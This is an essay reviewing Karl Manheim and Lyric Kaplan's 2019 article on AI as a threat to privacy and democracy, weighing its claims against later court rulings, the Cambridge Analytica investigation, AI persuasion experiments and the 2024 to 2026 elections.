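# Karl Manheim on artificial intelligence as a risk to privacy and democracy

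## Manheim's route to AI law and the 2019 argument about privacy

Karl Manheim, an American constitutional lawyer and professor at Loyola Law School, Los Angeles, has turned in recent years to the legal risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote a long article on those risks for the Yale Journal of Law and Technology with Lyric Kaplan, then an associate in the privacy group of the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim and Kaplan (2019) argue that AI lets companies, governments and political operatives assemble scattered personal data into detailed profiles and use them to steer what people buy and how they vote. They think American law does little to stop this, partly because Congress passed its last major privacy statute in 1986, before the web existed. They want Congress to write laws specifically for AI. Their claims about elections depend on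 their claims about privacy, since a campaign that targets individual voters needs the same profiles an advertiser does.

Manheim came to AI law late. He joined Loyola's full-time faculty in 1984, after a visiting professorship there and work in the Santa Monica City Attorney's Office. Loyola Law School's faculty profile, *Manheim, Karl M*, lists his articles from the following decades on rent control, the taking of private property, federalism and California's ballot initiatives. He volunteers for the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and has argued several significant cases in the California Supreme Court, including one on Proposition 103, a voter initiative on insurance regulation.

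Manheim came to technology through intellectual property. He co-directed a law and technology program that Loyola ran with the California Institute of Technology, wrote about patents on human genomes in 2002, and published an economic analysis of internet domain names with Lawrence Solum in 2003. In 2007 he served as special counsel to the House Judiciary subcommittee on courts, the internet and intellectual property. Loyola Law School lists Technology & Privacy and Artificial Intelligence & Law among his courses. Manheim and Kaplan start with which rights profiling systems affect and whom those rights bind, whereas a computer scientist might have started with how well the systems predict.

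The article grew out of a lecture at Kansai University in Osaka in April 2018, a few weeks after newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to profile American voters. Manheim and Kaplan dated their draft October 25, 2018, and were still editing it in April 2019.

They use "AI" to mean the systems of that time. They describe expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote, and machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data by statistical methods. Deep learning, a stronger form of machine learning, uses layers of artificial neurons. They call all of these narrow AI, meaning special-purpose programs that outperform people at particular tasks. They mention general and superhuman AI as later stages, but set aside the risk of human extinction. Humans "may not be at risk as a species," they write, but democratic institutions and values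 are. Their argument doesn't depend on future kinds of AI, so later evidence can test it directly.

### Two kinds of privacy

American privacy law began in 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right "to be let alone", apparently with the new portable Kodak camera in mind. In 1960 William Prosser sorted the resulting court decisions into four wrongs for which a person could sue: intruding on someone's seclusion, publishing embarrassing private facts, portraying someone in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness. These rules protect people from the distress of having intimate facts exposed through highly offensive conduct. They fit profiling poorly, because a company can record many mundane facts about a shopper without offending anyone.

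Manheim and Kaplan therefore work mainly with two broader ideas of privacy. Informational privacy is a person's right to control the flow of information about them, including information they share in confidence. Decisional privacy, which they also call autonomy, is the right to make choices without intrusion. The US Constitution names neither. Courts inferred decisional privacy in cases such as *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), on marital privacy, and *Roe v. Wade* (1973), on abortion. Informational privacy has even weaker legal support, because the Supreme Court assumed such a right in 1977 and then questioned it in 2011.

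The authors argue that people who hold private information about someone may be able to influence or control what that person does, so a loss of informational privacy can become a loss of decisional privacy.

Events since 2019 illustrate the argument in a way Manheim and Kaplan did not foresee. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian wrote in 2025 that investigators now use data from menstrual trackers to pursue people who seek abortions. He also pointed to a jury's finding that Meta had broken California privacy law by recording the health information of millions of women through the period-tracking app Flo. In the abortion cases, app data bears on a private decision through the threat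 of prosecution, whereas Manheim and Kaplan had a subtler kind of pressure in mind.

### From scattered data to a profile

Their argument starts with data collection. Websites place cookies, small files that follow a user from site to site. Other trackers, such as "web beacons" and "pixel tags", can record how long someone stays on a page, how far they scroll, which site they came from and what device they use. Phones, street cameras, license plate readers and the Internet of Things (networked sensors in homes, cars and wearable devices) also collect data. Users could turn on a "Do Not Track" setting in their browsers, but no rule required websites to honor it and most ignored it.

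AI first matters to the argument because it gives companies a reason to collect data. Supervised machine learning, which is trained on labeled examples, needs many accurate examples, and more of them generally improve its predictions. Manheim and Kaplan infer that the company with the best data will win, even if a competitor has a better algorithm. Companies therefore have an incentive to collect more data than their services need and to reuse it for undisclosed purposes. Venkatasubramanian calls the same dynamic a "surveillance ratchet": predictions create demand for data, and the data make further predictions worth selling.

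Data fusion merges and correlates datasets that may each reveal little about anyone, until the scattered facts form a profile of one person. For example, a pharmacy receipt, a phone's overnight location and a list of search terms can indicate an illness when linked to one name. Manheim and Kaplan say that combined databases can expose buying habits, health, religion and political preferences. They see a parallel in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had tracked a car by GPS. Five justices reasoned that long-term tracking intrudes on privacy because the locations together give a detailed picture of a person's life, even if each trip happened in public. This reasoning is known as the mosaic theory. An overlapping majority formally decided the case on a different ground, the physical trespass of attaching the device.

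How much a profile reveals about an individual is open to doubt. Venkatasubramanian stresses that an AI prediction draws on patterns across many people. When a system predicts how someone will behave, it has only put them in a class whose members behave that way on average. This point weakens one part of Manheim and Kaplan's argument and supports another. If profiles are group averages, they are less useful to a manipulator than the phrase "our most intimate personal details" suggests. But a bank or a police department may still act on the average, harming people who don't fit it.

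Companies often answer that they remove names before they analyze or share data. The usual legal vocabulary distinguishes anonymization, which strips out identifying information so that nobody can trace the source, from pseudonymization, which replaces identifiers with codes that someone could reverse. Manheim and Kaplan think the distinction is failing, because AI can re-identify people by finding relationships between apparently unrelated data. They give four examples:

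- Researchers at the University of Melbourne re-identified some Australian patients from supposedly anonymous medical billing records.
- Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2015, studied credit card metadata. They found that even coarse versions of such data provide little anonymity, and that women are easier to re-identify than men.
- Liangyuan Na and colleagues (2018) applied machine learning to large national datasets on physical activity, from which the compilers had already removed protected health information. Manheim and Kaplan give the re-identification accuracy as 95%.
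- After the release of New York taxi records for 2014, a researcher picked out celebrities along with their pick-up points, destinations, fares and tips.

The examples are strong evidence that removing names protects privacy poorly, but weaker evidence about AI. Manheim and Kaplan describe machine learning at work only in the activity study, and a patient person with a second source of information can link some records without it. The problem was also familiar before 2018. In 2014, a council of presidential science advisers had called for a wholesale rethinking of privacy protections because of the "erosion of anonymity". Manheim and Kaplan can fairly claim that AI makes the linking easier. They concede more generally that some of the practices they describe predate AI, and say that AI makes each of them more efficient.

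The 95% matching rate means that records from the same person resemble one another closely enough for a program to pair them. To learn the person's name, an attacker still needs another dataset that includes it. Data fusion makes such a dataset likely to be available, so the two steps in the argument support each other.

### Persuasion, manipulation and consent

Online behavioral advertising pays for the profile. Advertising technology companies act as intermediaries between websites or apps with space to sell and advertisers who want to fill it. They use AI to choose an advertisement for a particular user in a particular context, which requires massive amounts of personal data. This use of data is a loss of informational privacy. The argument extends to decisional privacy with the claim that such advertising can create psychological "wants" that feel to the user like reasoned choices.

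Manheim and Kaplan place influence on a continuum from persuasion through manipulation to coercion, because no single feature of an advertisement marks the point where it stops informing a choice and starts determining it. Advertisers move further along the continuum when they have more detailed information about people, which lets them exploit known weaknesses more effectively. Secrecy has the same effect, because people who don't know why they are seeing a message can't discount it. Manheim and Kaplan say that ordinary advertising may annoy people but seldom raises these concerns. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about where the boundaries lie, and they don't propose any of their own.

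That leaves the argument short of evidence on its most important point. The pages on advertising cite no experiment that measures how much more a behavioral advertisement influences people than an untargeted one. Collection and profiling are well documented, and people who are profiled lose control over their information almost by definition. Whether they also lose control over their decisions is an empirical question that depends on how strongly the advertisements influence them. A targeted advertisement for running shoes may only save a runner some time, and the claim about "subverting free will" depends on a much larger effect.

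Manheim and Kaplan think users' consent to all this is mostly meaningless. Companies don't negotiate their terms, so a person who objects to the data collection has to go without the service. Hardly anyone reads the terms. They cite an estimate from Carnegie Mellon researchers that reading every privacy policy a person typically encounters would take 76 eight-hour days. Users who opt out of personalized advertising also often believe, wrongly, that they have stopped the data collection.

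Manheim and Kaplan support this with two surveys from 2018. In an IBM survey, 78% of US consumers called a company's ability to protect their data "extremely important", but only 20% completely trusted companies to do it. In a survey by the marketing firm Blue Fountain Media, 90% of participants were very concerned about privacy on the internet, and 60% downloaded apps without reading the terms. Manheim and Kaplan read the gap between worry and behavior as a sign that people feel powerless. The results would look the same if people disliked the data collection but wanted the service enough to accept it. Telling these explanations apart would take a study in which users could keep the service and refuse the tracking, perhaps for a price.

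The authors do put a price on the exchange, from the company's side. They say that a North American user is worth over $1,000 to Facebook, and a footnote gives the sum. Revenue per user was $13.54 a quarter, or $54.16 a year. To turn a yearly income into a single present value they divide by an interest rate of 3%:

$13.54 × 4 = $54.16, and $54.16 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $1,805.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on assumptions. Dividing by a rate assumes that the user never leaves and always brings in the same income. At 10%, a rate that allows for more risk, the same user is worth about $542. The calculation also uses revenue, from which Facebook still has to pay its costs. The footnote dates the revenue to 2016, but the newspaper article behind it appeared on January 28 of that year, so the quarter was probably an earlier one. The $1,805 is roughly how much future revenue a user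 represents to the platform if nothing changes. It does not measure what the user's data would sell for, how much harm the user suffers, or what payment the user would accept for giving up privacy.

The same footnote contains a number that supports the opposing argument. Manheim and Kaplan cite a study by Jay Corrigan and colleagues, who paid people to stop using Facebook and estimated that users derive over $1,000 of value from it annually. They introduce this with "similarly", as though it matched their own figure of $1,805, but that figure is a lump sum and the $1,000 is a yearly benefit. Over a year, the user gains more than eighteen times what Facebook earned per user.

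This is the best reply to their account of advertising, and they partly concede it. They write that behavioral advertising lowers search costs for consumers and placement costs for sellers, and that advertising revenue supports services "that would not otherwise be free". The concession is limited, because advertising paid for newspapers and broadcasting long before anyone could profile a reader. The strength of the reply depends on how much of the revenue requires tracking, and the article has no figure for that. Its closest evidence is the fall in Facebook's share price on July 26, 2018, when the company lost about 20% of its value. They report that many analysts blamed new European privacy rules and a retreat from selling user data. The fall shows that investors expected privacy rules to cost Facebook money, but not whether Facebook would have had to start charging its users. A user who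 values the service at $1,000 a year could also reasonably object to not knowing what it collects.

### When the government wants the data

For a constitutional lawyer, the greater danger is that the government can use what companies collect, and here Manheim and Kaplan rely on the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a warrant. Under the doctrine, this protection generally does not cover information that a person has given to someone else. The Supreme Court developed the rule in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned checks and deposit slips held by a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned the numbers a person dialed on a landline. In both cases, the Court reasoned that customers had handed over the information voluntarily and had taken the risk that the company would pass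 it on.

As companies collect more data through trackers and apps, a rule about deposit slips comes to cover travel histories, searches and medical records. Federal statutes protect some health, credit and communications records, but Manheim and Kaplan note that these laws cover only a small fraction of the entities that hold data, and that most privacy rules make exceptions for law enforcement. They conclude that the government may obtain information about you from anyone who has it, unless a statute or common-law rule says otherwise.

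That description of the third-party doctrine was already too broad when they published it. In June 2018 the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States*, which held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to those records. The article never mentions *Carpenter*, although its draft is dated four months after the decision and it discusses *Jones*, the decision on which *Carpenter* built. The omission doesn't defeat their argument, because *Carpenter* left the doctrine in place for bank records and dialed numbers.

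On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police also conduct a search when they obtain a short stretch of phone location data from a technology company. The case began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. With no suspect, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to produce location records for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google first gave them data on 19 unnamed users. Police narrowed the list to nine, received two hours of those users' movements inside and outside the circle, and then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

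Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treats the case as an easy extension of *Carpenter*. The cell tower records in *Carpenter* showed a phone's position about 101 times a day, to within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within about 20 meters. The government argued that two hours of such data reveal little. Kagan answered that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer is private, and that police can choose which two hours to look at.

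The government also argued that users had consented. It said that nobody can live normally without a phone, but that users choose to switch on Location History and so share their movements voluntarily. The majority's answer closely resembled the 2019 article's argument. Google repeatedly prompted people to enable the feature, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record them, or that the government might see the result. The majority called exposing the data to Google "the automatic price of conventional cell-phone usage". This supports Manheim and Kaplan's view that a tap on a screen is weak evidence of a choice, though the Court applied that conclusion only against the government, and Google needed no better consent than before to collect the data for itself.

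The vote was 6 to 3. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location record as Chatrie's property. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have applied the third-party doctrine because Chatrie had opted in and the police had sought only a few hours of data around a public place. Alito also thought the ruling would change little in practice. Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Other apps still collect locations, however, and police will now normally need a warrant to get those records. The court of appeals must still decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid.

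The law is unsettled for data other than location. According to NC Criminal Law, the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general. Yet in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, decided before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Fallon, a litigator at Robinson+Cole, cites that case to show how aggressively some courts still apply the doctrine. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* adds that the Supreme Court has never fully explained why phone locations are protected from the police but bank records and dialed numbers are not.

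*Chatrie* also does not address whether agencies may buy from data brokers what they would otherwise need a warrant to demand, and Just Security warns that such purchases may escape the Fourth Amendment. For the trade in profiles that Manheim and Kaplan describe, this is the largest remaining gap, because an agency that can buy a fused profile does not need to serve a warrant on Google.

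## The 2019 argument about elections and democratic institutions, tested against later evidence

Manheim and Kaplan think the political use of AI is a greater danger than the loss of privacy, and they describe four ways it can damage self-government. Attackers can use AI to break into election systems. Campaigns and foreign governments can use it to profile voters, much as advertisers profile shoppers, and steer them. It can fabricate and spread news, including "deepfakes", which are synthetic images, audio or video of things that never happened. Finally, so much falsehood may circulate that people stop trusting the press. Manheim and Kaplan also argue that AI threatens equality, because opaque and biased algorithms increasingly shape public decisions and American constitutional law can do little about them.

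### How much of the 2016 interference was AI

Most of the paper's evidence about elections comes from 2016. Russian operatives tried to get into election software and equipment in at least 21 states and attacked a voting software company. They also stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, ran fake American accounts on social media. The day before WikiLeaks published the first of Podesta's emails, Russian operatives sent 18,000 tweets to American voters.

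Manheim and Kaplan call this "a highly adaptive AI operation" involving 3,841 accounts, but neither the posts nor the email thefts required machine learning. According to the federal indictment they cite, the agency employed hundreds of people, some on night shifts, who invented American personas and wrote posts for them. The email thefts relied on spearphishing, which means sending a particular person a message that tricks them into giving up a password.

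Manheim and Kaplan also credit AI too readily in other examples. They say the winner of a 2016 Defense Department hacking contest defeated attacks with deep learning, but that program mainly traced the possible paths through software and fed it many unusual inputs. They also cite the 22 million public comments on the repeal of net neutrality, most of them fake, as an example of AI tools spreading rumors. But New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of those comments with simple automated software, and that a campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for another 8.5 million.

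Machine learning did matter in 2016 in one respect, because platforms used it to decide which posts people saw. Manheim and Kaplan discuss YouTube's recommendations at some length, and these are a better example of its role than the Russian accounts. Experiments on such ranking have given mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. Switching some of them from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one made no significant difference to political polarization. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered feeds on X to increase or reduce users' exposure to hostile partisan content, which shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Manheim and Kaplan also cite a study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues (2018), which found that false stories traveled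 further than true ones. But the difference came from people, because bots in that study spread both kinds equally.

Manheim and Kaplan concede that some influence efforts are "just good old psychological warfare". Judging by the evidence, that describes most of what the Russians did in 2016.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm they call the "poster child" for misusing data, is a better test because it did use machine learning on voters. In their account, the Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan and graduate students harvested the data of 87 million American Facebook users without consent. A personality quiz scored people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In a method called psychographic profiling, the firm then used AI to combine the scores with up to 5,000 data points on each user and predict personality, emotions and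 political preferences. The firm worked for the Republicans Ted Cruz, Ben Carson and Donald Trump, and sent out as many as 50,000 ad variants a day. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that he had put Trump in the White House.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, later seized the firm's computers and tried to reconstruct what it had done. The ICO's letter to Parliament of October 2, 2020 corrects several of these details. About 300,000 people worldwide used Kogan's app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook's estimate of up to 87 million people covers everyone the app reached worldwide. The data that Kogan passed to Cambridge Analytica eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters.

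The figure of 5,000 data points came from the firm's own marketing, and the ICO thought it might be an exaggeration. The ICO found evidence of some of the datasets the firm had in September 2015, including voter files with about 50 items per person, two sets of consumer data with about 500 and 3,000 items, about 570 Facebook "likes", and only ten psychographic items. A person who appeared in all of them would have had about 4,130 data points. Most of these came from companies that sell such data legally.

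According to the ICO, the firm's analysts mostly used free, widely available software and tried different standard models until one predicted well. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees doubted the firm's public claims. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential race, but couldn't establish which data went into which campaign.

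Manheim and Kaplan also say the firm used psychographic profiling in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The ICO found no involvement beyond some early work on membership data from the UK Independence Party, and concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used because the data the firm received was about Americans.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that newspapers had reported the letter as though it cleared everyone, when it was a limited reply to a committee's questions. The objection is fair, because the ICO had fined Facebook £500,000 and Nix was barred from running a company for seven years. The ICO also did not measure whether the advertisements worked. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote in 2018 that "we may never know" whether voters were unknowingly influenced (quoted in the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation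 into the Use of Data Analytics*, 2018).

Cambridge Analytica is good evidence for Manheim and Kaplan's account of data fusion, since a small firm could buy and merge records on well over 100 million Americans, but it does little to show that psychographic profiles can change votes. The best support for that idea comes from commercial advertising. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) reported that Facebook advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. But Facebook's advertising system chose which users saw each version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

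### What experiments say about changing votes

Manheim and Kaplan cite an experiment that Facebook ran during the 2010 congressional elections as evidence that a platform can affect an election. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) described it in *Nature*. About 60 million American adults saw a notice that it was election day, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. About 600,000 people saw the notice without the pictures, and a similar number saw nothing. The researchers checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no notice. The version without faces made no difference. Bond and colleagues estimated that the notice produced 340,000 extra votes, including its effect on friends of the people who saw it.

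Manheim and Kaplan, citing the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, present Facebook's 2010 experiment as "digital gerrymandering". Zittrain used that term for a hypothetical case in which Facebook shows the voting notice only to people likely to support one side. In 2010 Facebook assigned people at random, so the notice had no partisan aim. Zittrain's worry is still reasonable. If Facebook had prompted a million supporters of one candidate and the same effect held, about 3,900 more of them would have voted. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A platform could target voters this way with a simple banner and a guess at each user's party, without a psychological profile.

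The evidence that Russian tweets influenced voters is much weaker. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and checked which accounts' posts could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans were the most exposed. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. This was an observational study of a single platform, so it can't exclude small effects. It also didn't test the effect of the stolen emails, which reached voters mainly through the news.

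Later experiments on conversational AI support Manheim and Kaplan's general fear better than their own evidence did. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in conversations with 2,306 Americans. A chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier elections. A chatbot favoring Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about ten points among opposing voters.

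*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes such chatbots persuasive. Training models to persuade made them considerably more persuasive, as did telling them to pack their answers with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

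This is a problem for Manheim and Kaplan's argument that the loss of privacy threatens elections. They describe a manipulator who needs an intimate profile of each voter, but the chatbots persuaded people nearly as well without one. If that holds outside experiments, a strong privacy law would protect people's information but do little to stop AI persuasion.

AI models can also persuade people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults. Some talked to a model that urged them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, while a control group talked to one about something neutral. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and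 entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 conditions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Giving people information changed their opinions most, but in the second study it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so it looks more like the effect of Facebook's turnout notice than like changing people's minds.

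These effects are large, but the participants were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a campaign may struggle to get voters into such a conversation, and that signing a petition takes little effort. A banner that moves 0.39% of 60 million people can matter more than a chatbot that moves 20% of the few who talk to it.

### AI in elections from 2024 to 2026

Generative AI seems to have affected the 2024 elections less than many people expected. There were real incidents, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary. But the Social Science Research Council concludes that many of the predicted threats never appeared in large volumes and that generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence of an effect on that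 year's European elections. Campaigns were also wary of the tools. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and found only a handful of candidates using them.

The record is limited, though. A few months before the 2024 presidential election, Brookings noted that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples of AI election content. Researchers can't count what people send each other privately, and they may miss the most convincing fakes.

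By the midterms of November 3, 2026, campaigns had become more willing to use AI in their advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thinks this is an underestimate because AI is hard to detect. Republican campaigns and allied groups produced more than 80% of the advertisements, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

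Many of these were far from the covert, individually tailored propaganda that Manheim and Kaplan describe. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign paid for a video of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) called it obviously fabricated. Viewers could know who was behind it and that it was fake. Others are harder to dismiss as jokes, such as one that showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". The spending shows only that campaigns expect such advertisements to work. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their effect was still unknown.

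Foreign operations now fit the 2019 description better than they did in 2016. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Ahmed (2026) describes this case in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, along with tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute. The chatbots it tested consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Manheim and Kaplan had quoted a warning that an AI trying to detect fakes "always loses". It would be fairer to say that it usually loses, but they identified the problem early.

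Chatbots played a modest role as a source of information in the midterms, and their answers were mostly accurate. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used one for information about the election. Users asked for facts much more often than for advice on whom to support. An audit of questions about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, found most kinds of answer accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, with worse results in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8% is still high for questions about where to vote. More people also see AI answers than seek them out. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, about two in five voters had already received election details in an AI search summary. Some campaigns now put chatbots into text messages to voters, which could let them reach people without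 paying them to take part, as the persuasion experiments had to.

### Trust in the press and the Democracy Index

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks the main harm from deepfakes is that people dismiss real material as fake, rather than that they believe false material. Manheim and Kaplan made much the same point seven years earlier. They wrote that fabricated stories come with claims that accurate but unwelcome reporting is also fake, and that the two together wear down trust in the press.

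It is harder to blame AI for the fall in trust in the mass media. Manheim and Kaplan cite Gallup's 2016 figure, then a record low, when 32% of Americans said they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, down from 72% in 1976. The figure rose to 45% in 2018, while platforms continued to rank news by algorithm, and fell to 28% in 2025. A long decline with a sharp partisan swing in the middle probably has several causes.

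Manheim and Kaplan's use of the Democracy Index has a similar weakness. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, compiles the index each year by scoring countries from 0 to 10 on elections, government, participation, political culture and civil liberties. It calls those above 8 "full democracies". Manheim and Kaplan open their article by saying that the United States fell to a "flawed democracy" in the 2017 edition. They write that Russian interference and Cambridge Analytica "played a large part" in the public disaffection behind the fall.

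The Economist Intelligence Unit demoted the United States in the 2016 edition of its index, when the country's score slipped from 8.05 to 7.98, and the score did not change in 2017. It attributed the demotion to a long decline in trust that had begun before the 2016 election. Most Americans first heard of Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data in March 2018, two months after the 2017 edition appeared, so anger about it can't have lowered either score. The US score had dropped further, to 7.85, by the 2024 edition. The index documents the decline that worries Manheim and Kaplan, but it doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of polarization, disputed elections or other causes.

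### Algorithms and constitutional review

The claim about equality depends less on what happened in 2016. Manheim and Kaplan argue that two rules of American law leave people unprotected when an algorithm treats them unfairly.

Under the state action doctrine, most constitutional rights bind government and not private companies. A platform can silence a user, or a lender can reject an applicant, without violating the Constitution. As private companies take over more of public life, constitutional rights cover less of it. The intent requirement is another limit. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. had failed a written test far more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that the unequal result did not violate equal protection unless someone had intended to discriminate. Manheim and Kaplan reason that intent usually requires a human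 being, so a decision made by an algorithm may be beyond the Constitution's reach "no matter how biased or opaque" it is.

Manheim and Kaplan's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis was charged over a drive-by shooting. They say he was found guilty for his conduct in the shooting, but he denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a score from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't examine how it had weighed his answers. He argued that this denied him due process.

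The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his own answers and criminal record for mistakes and that the judge was free to disregard the score. It also set limits that Manheim and Kaplan leave out. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must have other reasons for the sentence. They must also receive a written warning about the tool's weaknesses, including concerns about racial bias. It is unclear how much this warning influences a judge who has already seen "high risk".

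*Loomis* is an odd example of an algorithm escaping review. The state action doctrine was no obstacle because a judge is part of the government, and the court decided the constitutional question. Manheim and Kaplan discuss COMPAS alongside neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow, but COMPAS was secret for commercial reasons, and a court could order the company to disclose its formula. In 2017 a federal judge allowed teachers in Houston to pursue a due process claim because they couldn't check the secret calculations behind their performance scores. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the growing role of private contractors in government decisions as a reason to strengthen judicial review, which assumes that courts can still provide a remedy.

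The case for bias rests on ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, which in 2016 compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with new charges over the next two years. Manheim and Kaplan report its conclusion that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. They don't report Northpointe's reply, which was that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's data support both statements:

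| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows and Northpointe on the idea behind the third. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why they conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders the program misses. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is then

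*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*).

In Broward County, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When *p* differs between groups, an imperfect program with the same *V* and *M* for both must wrongly flag a larger share of the group with the higher *p*. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more. The data record who was charged with a new crime rather than who committed one, so unequal policing could account for part of the difference in *p*.

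Manheim and Kaplan's point about intent still holds. COMPAS did not use race as an input; if it had, that alone would have triggered strict scrutiny. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will hurt one group more is not the same as intending that harm. A county could therefore read ProPublica's table and keep using the scores because they save time, without violating equal protection.

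## The laws Manheim and Kaplan proposed, and what had been enacted by 2026

Manheim and Kaplan say American privacy law is weak partly because Congress writes it one industry at a time. Separate federal statutes cover health records, financial data, telemarketing, spam, hacking and electronic communications, and different agencies enforce them. State laws fill some of the gaps but differ from one another. New Jersey requires a company to notify the state police after a data breach, while Maryland requires it to notify the attorney general before telling the people affected.

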